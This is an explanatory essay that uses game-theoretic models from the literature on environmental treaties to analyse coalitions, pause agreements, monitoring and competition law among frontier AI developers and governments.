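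A coalition of three holds back whatever the other seven do, but its worth depends on how they organise themselves.

| How the seven outsiders are grouped | Outsiders that race | Worth of the coalition of three |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 7 | −21 |
| A group of five and a pair | 2 | −6 |
| A group of four and a group of three | 0 | 0 |

When a coalition's payoff depends on how outsiders group themselves, the model needs a separate value for the coalition under each possible grouping. Game theorists call this assignment of values a partition function.

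To give a coalition's worth as a single number, a modeller has to assume how outsiders behave. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) uses the "γ-worth" introduced by Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens, which assumes that the coalition acts as one player, each outsider acts alone, and the result is a Nash equilibrium. With ten developers, every smaller coalition has a negative worth by this measure. If all ten hold back, each gets 0, so an equal division is in the core.

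This result depends on what happens after a developer leaves. Under the γ-worth, the other nine split up and race, which leaves the deserter with −7.5. If the nine stayed together, the deserter would get 1.5. Giving all ten developers 1.5 to stay would take 15, but the coalition has 0 to divide, so no division would keep everyone in.

The threat to split up is hard to believe, because the nine would each get −7.5 if they split up and −1 if they continued without the deserter. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, criticises economists who assume away the free-riding problem by relying on punishments nobody would want to carry out.

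Outsiders may also respond to a coalition by doing less. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with three players who contribute to a public good, such as safety research that anyone can use. Acting alone, each contributes 1/4. If two of them form a coalition, they raise their contributions to 1/3 each, and the third cuts its own to 1/6. The three players' combined payoff rises from 21/16 to 4/3, but the pair's falls from 7/8 to 31/36, so the two would do better not to form a coalition.

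### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

Economists who study environmental treaties usually test whether a coalition is stable using two conditions that researchers first applied to price-fixing cartels in 1983. A coalition is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. Both conditions assume that no one else joins or leaves, although the remaining members may change their behaviour.

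The table checks coalitions of different sizes among the ten developers.

| Members | Each member gets | A member that left would get | Each outsider gets | An outsider that joined would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −7 |
| 3 | −7 | −7.5 | −4.5 | −6 |
| 4 | −6 | −4.5 | −3.5 | −5 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.5 | no outsiders | no outsiders |

A coalition of two is not stable, because a third developer would join. If one member of a coalition of three leaves, the other two race, so all ten developers race and the payoff of the one that left falls from −7 to −7.5. An outsider that joins the three loses its gain from racing, and its payoff falls from −4.5 to −6. A coalition of three is therefore stable. With four or more members, a developer gains 1.5 by leaving, because the remaining members still don't race.

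The coalition of three leaves every developer better off than if all ten raced, when each would get −7.5. But most of the benefit goes to the outsiders, who gain 3 each, while the members gain 0.5 each. The developers' combined payoff rises from −75 to −52.5, which is 30% of the way to the 0 they would get if all held back.

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) analyzes two models of treaties that no third party can enforce. In both, treaties do little to improve on what countries would do without them. Grabisch and colleagues, reviewing later work, report that stable coalitions typically have two or three countries, and at most four when benefits and costs are quadratic.

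The stable coalition is smallest when cooperation matters most. In the next table, the gain from racing stays at 2.5, while the harm that each racing developer does to every developer varies.

| Harm per racing developer | Stable coalition | Combined gain if all ten hold back | Share of that gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 35 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 75 | 30% |
| 2 | 2 | 175 | 20% |

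When each racer does more harm, a smaller group is enough to make restraint worthwhile for its members. Others can then keep racing, relying on that group to hold back. For frontier AI, this suggests that greater danger alone will not produce a broad agreement, at least while each developer still gains by racing.

The size of stable coalitions depends on the form of the costs and benefits. In *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, Karp and Simon (2012) point out that economists had based the consensus that stable coalitions are small on particular examples, and they analyse a model without fixed functional forms. If the cost of cutting pollution rises slowly, for instance, large coalitions can be stable. In the weakest-link version of the race, where one racer is enough to harm everyone, all ten developers can hold back without a treaty because none gains by racing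 alone.

A far-sighted developer would also consider whether its departure would lead others to leave, as countries do in a model by Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis (2006). If the ten developers reason this way, coalitions of three, six and nine are stable. A member that leaves a coalition of nine gets 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 for as long as the other eight hold back. But two more members then leave, the coalition settles at six, and the member that left first ends up with −1.5, compared with −1 if it had stayed. A coalition of all ten is still unstable, because a member that leaves can count on the other nine to keep holding back.

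### Ways to make a coalition larger

**Minimum participation.** Many treaties take effect only when enough countries have ratified them. If an agreement binds the ten developers only when all ten sign, a developer that refuses causes everyone to race and gets −7.5 instead of 0. Each developer therefore signs if it expects the others to. But once one has refused, the other nine would do better to drop the clause and hold back anyway, and a developer that expects this will refuse. The clause works only if the signatories can commit to racing when too few join.

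Thresholds also matter when they come from the problem itself. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models AI researchers who choose whether to follow an ethical norm. A researcher who follows it gives up a fraction c of an initial endowment. If too few people in the group follow the norm, everyone in it loses a fraction m with probability r. A researcher therefore gains by following the norm only if c is less than r × m and their choice decides whether the group reaches the threshold, which is rarely the case in a large group. In the paper's simulations, researchers are more likely to follow the norm when groups are small, c is low and the perceived risk of failure is high.

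A less ambitious agreement can have a similar effect. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2022) find in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* that coalitions can be large if signatories cooperate only partially. To see why, suppose that each member of the developers' coalition weighs harm to a fellow member only a fifth as much as harm to itself. This low weight makes restraint worthwhile only in a coalition of at least nine. If one of the nine left, the other eight would race, so none leaves.

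In the additive game, a developer that holds back gives up 1.5, while its restraint saves a coalition of three a total of 3. The three members could therefore offer each of the seven outsiders a side payment of slightly more than 1.5 to hold back. Members would end up with about −3.5 each instead of −7, and outsiders with about 1.5 each instead of −4.5.

But it is now better to receive payments than to make them. If one of the three payers leaves, the other two race but still pay the other eight developers to hold back, since each one that holds back saves the pair 2 and costs them 1.5. The developer that left gets −0.5, while the two remaining payers get −5.5 each. Neither of them leaves, because the last payer would not pay alone and everyone would race again. Eight of ten developers hold back, which is far better than three, provided that the promises to pay and to hold back are binding.

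Barrett finds that payments between countries have almost no effect on how much cooperation a treaty can sustain if countries keep paying only when it is in their interest. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, rich countries paid poor countries to take part. According to Barrett, this mainly replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions with the problem of getting them to pay.

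Payments can help more when countries differ, because those that can make cuts cheaply can do more and those that benefit most can pay them. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations Applied to Debris* (Singer and Musacchio, 2010) simulates an agreement among 12 countries to remove old satellites from orbit. It adds a third condition for stability, that the coalition's total payoff must be at least the sum of what each member could get by leaving alone. Members that do less than their share of the work pay those that do more. Of the 4,096 possible coalitions, 1,280 are stable. The best of these combines the three countries with the most launches and the three with the fewest, and achieves 46% of the clean-up that all 12 would achieve together. Several of the model's values were chosen for illustration, so the result shows that differences between countries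 can help but not how much they would help in AI.

**Penalties on outsiders.** In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed "climate clubs", whose members cut their emissions and charge a uniform tariff on imports from countries outside the club. Suppose the ten developers can form a similar club, and each member can impose a loss of 0.4 on each outsider, for example by refusing to trade with it. A club of three imposes a total loss of 1.2 on each outsider, less than the 1.5 an outsider gains by racing, so nobody joins. A club of five imposes a loss of 2, so every outsider prefers to join. Nobody leaves the club of five, because the remaining four members would impose a loss of 1.6. The club then grows until it includes all ten.

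Penalties therefore turn membership into an assurance game, in which joining is worthwhile if enough others have joined. It is hard to get from three members to five. It is also hard to make the threat believable, because a trade restriction usually hurts the countries that impose it too. Barrett thinks that the trade ban in the Montreal Protocol was credible mainly because members worried that production would move to countries outside the treaty. AI developers that hold back may similarly worry about losing customers to developers that race, which would give them a reason to support a ban on the outsiders' products. Barrett also argues that penalties are fair only against free riders, so members may need to compensate countries that have little interest in the problem.

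Even without penalties, restraint can become easier as more developers adopt it. Geoffrey Heal's *Formation of International Environmental Agreements* (1994) shows that such "reinforcement effects", or fixed costs, can protect a coalition from free-riding once it is large enough. In the ten-developer example, suppose that a developer's gain from racing falls by 0.2 for every other developer that holds back, perhaps because those holding back share safety methods that make careful development faster. Once eight others hold back, a developer would gain 0.9 from racing and lose 1, so the remaining developers hold back too.

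*Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, a VoxEU column, argues that climate negotiations should involve only the twenty or so largest emitters, and that emissions would still fall if the talks split into two or three competing treaties. The example of ten developers shows how several treaties could work. Three separate coalitions of three would all hold back, leaving one developer racing. If a member left, its two partners would race as well, so four developers would race and the departing member's payoff would fall from −1 to −1.5. Three small treaties therefore restrain nine developers, whereas a single treaty restrains three. This result assumes that no coalition reacts when another collapses.

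Merging developers into larger companies has a similar effect. A company that owned three of the ten developers and suffered three times the harm would hold back without any agreement.

**A weaker commitment.** Barrett distinguishes between "narrow but deep" and "broad but shallow" treaties. Suppose the harshest punishment the developers can credibly threaten would reduce a deserter's payoff by slightly more than 0.5. If all ten agree to race only two-thirds as fast, a deserter gains 0.5, so the agreement holds and each developer gets −5. Their combined payoff is −50, slightly better than the −52.5 that results when a coalition of three stops altogether. Full participation and good compliance can therefore be signs that a treaty asks for little. For some AI risks, even this comparison is too favourable to the shallow treaty, because slowing the race to a dangerous capability may only postpone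 the harm.

### Two models from 2026

Most treaty models check one coalition at a time without explaining how it formed. Grabisch and colleagues model that process by starting with no coalition and letting one country at a time join or leave. A move is more likely if it brings that country a larger gain. Each member's share depends on how much the coalition's worth changed when that member joined.

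In the example, pollution harms three of the four countries. If leaving a coalition has no cost, the process always ends with two of those three in a coalition. Total emissions fall from 15.65 to 14.40, which is 28% of the reduction that cooperation among all four would achieve (to 11.25).

Grabisch and colleagues then suppose that a country suffers a penalty for leaving, such as damage to its reputation. If that penalty is at least 1.424, no country leaves the full coalition. Before any gains are shared, country 4 gets 3.076 inside the coalition and 4.500 outside, so it loses 1.424 by belonging. The sharing rule then raises country 4's payoff to 4.500, and the other three countries still get more than they would alone.

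An exit cost keeps members from leaving a coalition but gives outsiders no reason to join. With an exit cost of 1.424, the four-country coalition forms only if country 4 starts the process, which it does 19% of the time. Otherwise the process still ends with a pair, because no third country wants to join. Similarly, an exit cost above 1.5 would hold a coalition of all ten developers together, but a fourth developer still would not join a coalition of three.

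Heitzig reaches a more optimistic conclusion by allowing agreements to nest. Two countries can sign an agreement, and their coalition can then sign a wider one with others. Everyone covered by an agreement must consent to it. Leaving requires everyone's consent in some versions of the model and only one member's in others. If an agreement ends, every wider agreement that includes it also ends. Players judge each step by its long-term consequences, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 measures how much weight they give to the future.

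In this model, a full coalition that forms never breaks up, whatever the discount factor. Heitzig proves that it will form under any one of several conditions:

- The discount factor is low enough that ending an agreement is never worthwhile.
- There are only three players.
- Every player prefers any version of the full coalition to any smaller arrangement, so that disputes over shares are small compared with the gains from cooperation.
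- Members divide the long-term gains from each agreement, not just the immediate ones, and every agreement benefits its signatories as a group in the long term.

Otherwise the players might form and dissolve smaller agreements forever. Heitzig proves that they cannot do this on a fixed schedule, but whether they could do it at random is still an open question. Patience makes the problem harder, because players who lose little by waiting can hold out for a better share. Faster negotiation has the same effect, and Heitzig notes that automated negotiators could speed negotiation up.

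The proof that a full coalition lasts depends on how a member can leave. Heitzig does not analyse cases in which one player withdraws and the rest continue without it. One of the ten developers would stay if its only way out were to end the whole agreement, which would give it a payoff of −7.5, but it would leave if it could withdraw alone and get 1.5. Treaties such as the Paris Agreement let one country withdraw while the others remain bound, and this kind of withdrawal causes most of the instability in Barrett's models.

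Heitzig also assumes that players can pay one another any amount needed to divide the gains. Governments could probably do this through trade or investment, but some of what they want from AI, such as military advantage, is hard to replace with money. Without such payments, the full coalition would still last once formed, but many of the results about how it forms would no longer hold.

### Coalitions of middle powers

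Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage through its market, regional influence or regulatory activity. Such countries have reason to worry about a race they can neither win nor stop. Under a 2025 proposal, they would form a coalition to prevent the development of superintelligence without waiting for the United States or China to join.

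The proposal combines several of the remedies above. The agreement would take effect once its members represented at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, so early signatories would not carry the burden alone. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. Penalties would increase as dangerous research increased, up to a full embargo, and in extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence. Staying outside would become less attractive as the coalition grew, and its proponents hope the superpowers would eventually prefer to join.

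In the running example, a group of countries with no developer cannot hold back any developer directly. If K joined them, they could stop B1 but not A1 or A2, so they would still have to persuade government A. Suppose that each racing developer does 1 unit of harm to each country and earns its own country 2.5. Lax rules are then worth 3 more than strict ones to government A, and 1.5 more to government B. The coalition's penalties would have to exceed 3 for A and 1.5 for B, so A, which has more developers, would be harder to persuade.

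Current AI investment suggests how large the penalties might have to be. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that private AI investment in the United States was close to $286 billion in 2025, and that five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. No group of middle powers could match this spending, but they would not need to, because penalties work by reducing the gains from racing.

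The United States could also pressure members one at a time, which would make leaving attractive even if the coalition as a whole could withstand the pressure. Heavier penalties for leaving might help, but they could discourage countries from joining. The proposal's supporters concede that even complete economic isolation might not deter a superpower that thought superintelligence was close.

Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues review, argues that middle powers' domestic regulation was never an effective way to restrain frontier development and has become counterproductive. That criticism applies most clearly to countries acting alone. In the ten-developer example, a penalty that achieves nothing when the coalition has three members brings in every developer when it has five. Whether middle powers could reach the equivalent of five members is an empirical question, and no comparable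 coalition has yet tried.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Under its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the two countries would begin as the only members of the governing council, which could later admit other states with leverage over AI. The small council is meant to make the agreement more responsive. MIRI also argues that the treaty could work without worldwide adoption if its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

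This matches the running example, where governments A and B are a sufficient coalition. Controlling the chips would also help against new developers in other countries, which the example leaves out. The main obstacle is that both governments have to want the treaty, and Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House expect them to refuse. The middle-power proposal can start without the superpowers' agreement, but it can't succeed until they give way.

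### When competition law stands in the way

Developers could try to form a coalition without their governments, but a pact between rivals to slow down may break competition law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines this problem in the United States. Competing developers might test one another's models, share incident reports, share safety methods or computing power, set common standards, or agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. American antitrust law restricts agreements that fix prices, divide up markets or limit output, and of these forms of cooperation, an agreed pause looks the most like a limit on output. The law can also apply when competitors share sensitive information.

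The risk of an investigation can deter developers from joining an agreement even if a court would side with them. In the ten-developer example, each member of the stable coalition gains only 0.5 from the agreement. A 5% chance of a legal penalty of 10 would cancel that gain, and the coalition would not form. The outsiders gain 3 each and face no legal risk.

In the running example, competition law also changes who has power. Suppose government A's law, which is intended to protect customers, prevents A1 and A2 from agreeing to hold back together. The three minimal sufficient coalitions that rely on both companies disappear, and the remaining three all include government A. Government A therefore becomes a veto player, so safety depends on its willingness to act, and the core gives it the whole gain from a safe outcome.

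Felstead proposes that Congress adapt existing legal protections for information sharing and joint research, and that regulators explain which kinds of safety cooperation are allowed. Anthropic has asked for such guidance. Until 2024, the two federal antitrust agencies had joint guidelines that recognised benefits from some collaborations between competitors. An exemption would have to be narrow, because companies could use a safety agreement to keep prices high or shut out smaller rivals. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, already runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement. Sharing test results is much easier to justify than a pause, but it does less to stop a race.

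An American exemption would not cover agreements with a foreign developer such as B1, which would also have to comply with the law in its own country.

### Choosing between good agreements

Actors that all want an agreement may still fail to reach one because they prefer different terms. Suppose governments A and B both want to limit racing, but A prefers to cap computing power and B prefers to require inspections.

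| | B proposes a cap | B proposes inspections |
|---|---|---|
| A proposes a cap | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A proposes inspections | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this Bach or Stravinsky, after two friends who want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Both agreements are equilibria, so once the governments settle on one, neither would leave it. But if each has to propose terms without knowing what the other will propose, there is also an equilibrium in which each proposes its own favourite with probability 0.6. They then fail to agree 52% of the time, and each gets an average of 1.2, less than it would get by accepting the other's terms.

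Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* applies this game to developers whose AI systems might one day bargain with one another. Systems built separately could use different standards for a fair agreement and end up in a destructive conflict, even if each did what its developer wanted. To prevent this, developers could make their systems compatible or build a single system together. Each option has versions that favour different developers. Building a joint system would also be close to a merger, which competition law may not allow.

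If one side can commit first, the other does best to accept its terms. In the example, government A could pass a law that caps computing power and makes inspections impossible, and B would then agree to the cap. But if both sides rush to commit, they can end up with incompatible laws and no agreement. Repeated negotiations may not help, because a party can refuse a good offer now in the hope of better terms later.

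The Center on Long-Term Risk sees an advantage in negotiating early, while developers do not yet know which terms will favour them and so care more about avoiding conflict than about which terms they agree on. As they learn more about their position, each has more reason to hold out for the agreement that suits it best.

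## Agreements that no one can enforce

Even if governments A and B settle on terms, no court can make them keep the agreement, so it has to be self-enforcing. The main way one rival can punish the other is to return to racing.

### The threat of a later race

In the static race models, each actor chooses once. Suppose instead that A1, A2 and B1 play the additive game every month and can see who raced. All three hold back until one of them races, and from then on they all race. Game theorists call this plan a grim trigger.

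A developer that keeps to the plan gets a payoff of 0 every month. If it breaks the plan, it gets 1.5 in the first month and −0.5 in every later month. Let d be the weight it gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's. The developer gains by breaking the plan if 1.5 is more than 0.5 × d/(1 − d), that is, if d is below 0.75. More patient developers keep to the plan without enforcement.

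The threat is believable in that racing is the best reply once the others race. But after a breach, all three would do better to forgive it and start again, and a developer that expects forgiveness has little to fear. Slow detection also weakens the threat. If the others need n months to notice a breach, the plan holds only if dⁿ is at least 0.75, which allows 28 months when d = 0.99 but only five when d = 0.95.

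Earlier work on AI races relied on direct punishment instead. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled pairs of developers competing for a large prize. At each step a developer works safely, which costs more, or unsafely, which is s times as fast. A developer that always works unsafely loses everything with probability p. If s = 1.5, the formulas give three ranges for p:

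- Below 33%, the developers earn more in total by cutting corners, and they do.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would earn more by working safely but still cut corners.
- Above 78%, they work safely without any outside pressure.

Punishing all unsafe work helps in the middle range of risk, but it also suppresses fast development in the low-risk range, where such development is beneficial in the model. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to pledge safe work, and punish only those that break their pledge. The punishment slows the offender down. Either the partner imposes it, losing some speed itself, or an institution such as the EU does. In their model, this produces more safety in the middle range than punishment alone, without suppressing fast development in the low-risk range.

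The 33% boundary reflects only the developers' earnings, so counting harm to the public would lower it. Punishment by a partner also works only if one developer can slow another down. K can do that to B1, but A1 cannot do it to A2. Punishment by an institution needs binding power, and nobody has that over both A and B.

### Pacing under a shared risk of disaster

The monthly game leaves out the lasting lead that a month of racing produces and the possibility that a disaster ends the game for everyone. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes both in a model of two AI developers.

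At every moment, each developer chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research or of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, so a developer that keeps racing eventually passes it. A disaster can strike only while the more capable developer is above the threshold. The hazard (the rate at which disasters strike) rises or stays level as the distance above the threshold grows. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits.

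At each moment, a developer with capability A whose rival has capability A′ earns a profit of e^(αA − βA′), where α > β > 0. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, so equal progress by both raises each one's profit at rate α − β. Developers discount future profits at rate r.

"Pacing" means that both developers advance at speed g, exactly along the threshold. Their profits grow at g(α − β) without any risk, so each developer's future is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) per unit of its current profit. If both race, profits grow faster but a disaster may end them, and the value is 1/(r − (α − β) + h), where the effective hazard h is the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing as much as the actual hazard does. Pacing is therefore at least as good for both when h is at least (1 − g)(α − β).

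Another limit determines whether racing can persist. Suppose a developer is ahead and its rival will race whatever the leader does. By slowing from speed 1 to g, the leader reduces the risk but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. The rival's progress is the same either way, so β does not matter. Racing is the leader's best reply as long as h is at most (1 − g)α.

With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

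| Effective hazard h | Range in the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Both race, and permanent pacing is impossible |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Both race, or both pace |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Both pace, and racing in every situation is not an equilibrium |

The table covers strategies that depend only on the developers' current capabilities and the safety threshold. Even in the equilibria where both pace, the leader keeps racing if capability is far above the threshold, because it would lose too much growth and face the risk while waiting for safety to catch up. An agreement to pace is therefore easier to reach before capability gets far ahead of safety.

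Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with an effective hazard of 0.9. One developer is at the threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the leader races against a rival that always races, it gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit. If it slows to speed g, the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the former leader has to race too and ends up with 0.3396, less than if it had raced from the start.

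But if the rival starts pacing once it has caught up, the formulas give the leader about 0.370. A leader that slows down loses about 0.005 if the rival races on and gains about 0.025 if it does not, so it should slow down if it thinks the rival is at least 17% likely to reciprocate. In the one-shot weakest-link game, a developer needed more than an 83% chance that both others would hold back. A leader needs less trust than that because it can test its rival's intentions and resume racing after losing only its small lead.

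A faster rise in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.3 anywhere above the threshold. At g = 0.5, the developers can only race. At g = 0.8, the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so pacing becomes possible, and at g = 0.9 racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium. A higher hazard or more patient developers also favour pacing. The benefit of faster safety growth is a reason to fund safety research besides the knowledge it produces, though in the model g is fixed and nobody pays for it.

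Developers that remember the past can also use a grim trigger. Fudenberg and Koh prove that it sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing, provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. No credible threat is harsher than mutual racing, so memory does not make permanent pacing possible at lower hazards. But if developers are patient enough, memory lets them sustain a riskier agreement, in which they take turns at risky development and both do better than they would by pacing.

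The model also assumes that everyone knows where the threshold is. If A1 thought it was higher than B1 did, A1 could believe it was pacing while B1 saw a breach and started to race. Both developers in the model count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about harm to the public, pacing would be easier to sustain.

### Models that rivals cannot see

Companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between building a model and deploying it. A model earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to rivals only once it is deployed. A developer that secretly races can therefore gain a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival has any reason to react.

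Pacing holds only if the lag is short enough. The table shows the longest lag that satisfies their condition, using the same α, β, r and g and a constant hazard above the threshold.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

With a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 0.61, a cheat builds a lead of about 0.30, which makes its profits about 36% higher than in a tied race until a disaster strikes. At a hazard of 1 or more, racing brings no gain even against a rival that never responds, so the lag no longer matters. These lags cannot be converted into months because Fudenberg and Koh did not fit the parameters to data, but the general result still applies that an agreement depends on quick detection when the danger is moderate.

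Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so openness makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Developers could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, follow their internal work. Amodei's September 2026 proposal to pace the frontier includes evaluators of this kind. In the running example, A1 and A2 could admit the same evaluator under the same law. B1 would have to admit someone country A trusts, or A would have to rely on spies.

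The assumption that an AI model is dangerous only after deployment is too optimistic, as the incidents during OpenAI's internal training and testing showed. If hidden models are already dangerous, a developer that cheats exposes both itself and its rival to disaster before the rival knows about the cheating.

### An agreement with a time limit

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI. His answer depends on how much time one country has to respond if the other secretly resumes work.

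The leading country is six months ahead of the follower. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by picking up knowledge from the leader, which closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops when the gap is G and a stays constant, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

As the gap closes, the follower has less to learn from the leader, so it slows down and takes longer than its original lag to catch up. In Gan's main example, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from learning from the leader, and a six-month lag takes 12 months to close. The leader can therefore pause alone for up to a year before the follower catches up.

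If both countries pause, the gap in their capabilities stays the same but the number of chips keeps growing, so a follower that cheats later in the pause has more computing power and catches up sooner. If computing power doubles every six months, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. An observer who looked only at the two countries' capabilities would miss this change.

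Gan then uses a game to work out how much monitoring the agreement needs. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring may reveal cheating while the rival still has time to react. The rival then restarts its own programme, because racing gives it 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. The cheat also gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the probability of timely detection is q, a country that cheats expects 3.2 − 2.2q. Keeping to the agreement gives 2.5, so a detection probability of 32% is enough to deter cheating.

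If inspectors make m findings per month on average and the response window is w months, the probability of a timely finding is 1 − e^(−mw). For this probability to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m and cooperation raises it by 1.5, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings per month. If the window is shorter than 6.9 months, the monitoring needed exceeds this limit. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months when the pause has lasted 18.9 months.

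| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring needed, findings per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but monitoring would cost so much that both countries would prefer the race, which has a payoff of 1.0. The agreement therefore ends, even though nobody has cheated.

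Gan varies the assumptions to see what moves the date.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The agreement cannot start |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
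| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | The agreement cannot start |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and so worth more to both countries, without helping a country that cheats catch up faster. The figure of 31.8 months comes from the length of Gan's pause, not from a breakdown. The pause lasts 36 months, and a country that cheated after month 31.8 would not catch up before it ended. The last row assumes that the follower is still six months behind but learns nothing from the leader. It then catches up in 4.4 months, so evenly matched rivals, who may have the most reason to fear a race, find it hardest to agree. If monitoring cost half as much, they could at least begin a pause.

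Gan treats the growth of computing power as given. An agreement that also froze the number of chips would stop the catch-up time from shrinking, but the freeze would need its own inspections. In the running example, K could help by selling no new chips to either country during a pause.

Gan describes the calibration as illustrative, so these dates are not forecasts. He writes that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and to control over the other country. His scenario takes its main figures from the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI. These figures include 18 months to go, at full speed, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, and a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way.

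The game uses milder risks than the scenario, a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race and 10% under cooperation. When Gan puts the scenario's figures into the game, a race carries an 80% risk, and the leader would rather wait than respond to a breach. Its threat to respond is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating until about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. The agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If he lowers the full-speed risk from 75% to 25%, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement holds only until month 0.1. Disagreement about the danger could therefore matter as much as the quality of the inspections.

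The game also counts being overtaken during the pause as a defeat. In Gan's physical model, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. If only the final milestone mattered, the follower would have no reason to cheat, so the agreement is fragile only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because it could give a country a military advantage.

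### When rules at home raise the risk abroad

Countries can also restrain their own companies with domestic rules, without an agreement. In Gan's scenario, some of these rules make the leading country's AI safer but the world more dangerous. One rule, a monthly risk ceiling, slows development just enough to keep the chance of catastrophe each month below a limit. Another requires companies to do research with models that are several months old. The table gives the probability of catastrophe.

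| Rule in the leading country | Leader's AI alone | Both countries, danger ends when one finishes | Both countries, danger continues until both finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 65% | 97% | 99% |
| Research with older models | 68% | 87% | 97% |

Both rules slow the leader mostly towards the end of the period, when its systems are most capable. The follower, which does less safety research, then has time to nearly catch up, so two dangerous programmes run at the same time. A rule that spreads the delay over the whole period works better. If the leader always spends 5% of its computing power on capability research and 25% on safety research, the risk falls from 80% to 41%.

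The harmful effect depends on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes, perhaps because the winner can protect everyone. Without that assumption, neither rule makes matters worse or helps much (last column). The assumption also makes a joint pause look more effective. A 24-month pause by both countries reduces the risk to 7% if the first to finish ends the danger, but only to 79% if the follower goes on to complete its own programme.

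In the running example, government A could order A1 and A2 to slow down just as B1 was catching up. Whether that reduced the danger would depend on when the order took effect and on what B1 did next. A rule that works well inside one country can therefore be a poor choice if that country has a close rival.

### Inspections, secrets and chips

Gan's monitoring cost covers only money and other resources. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn how the country builds its models or where it is vulnerable to attack. In Gan's game, if this loss of security were as large as the resource cost, each country's total monitoring cost would double and the agreement could not start. Inspections that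 leaked technical knowledge could also help the follower catch up faster, which would shorten the response window inspections are meant to protect.

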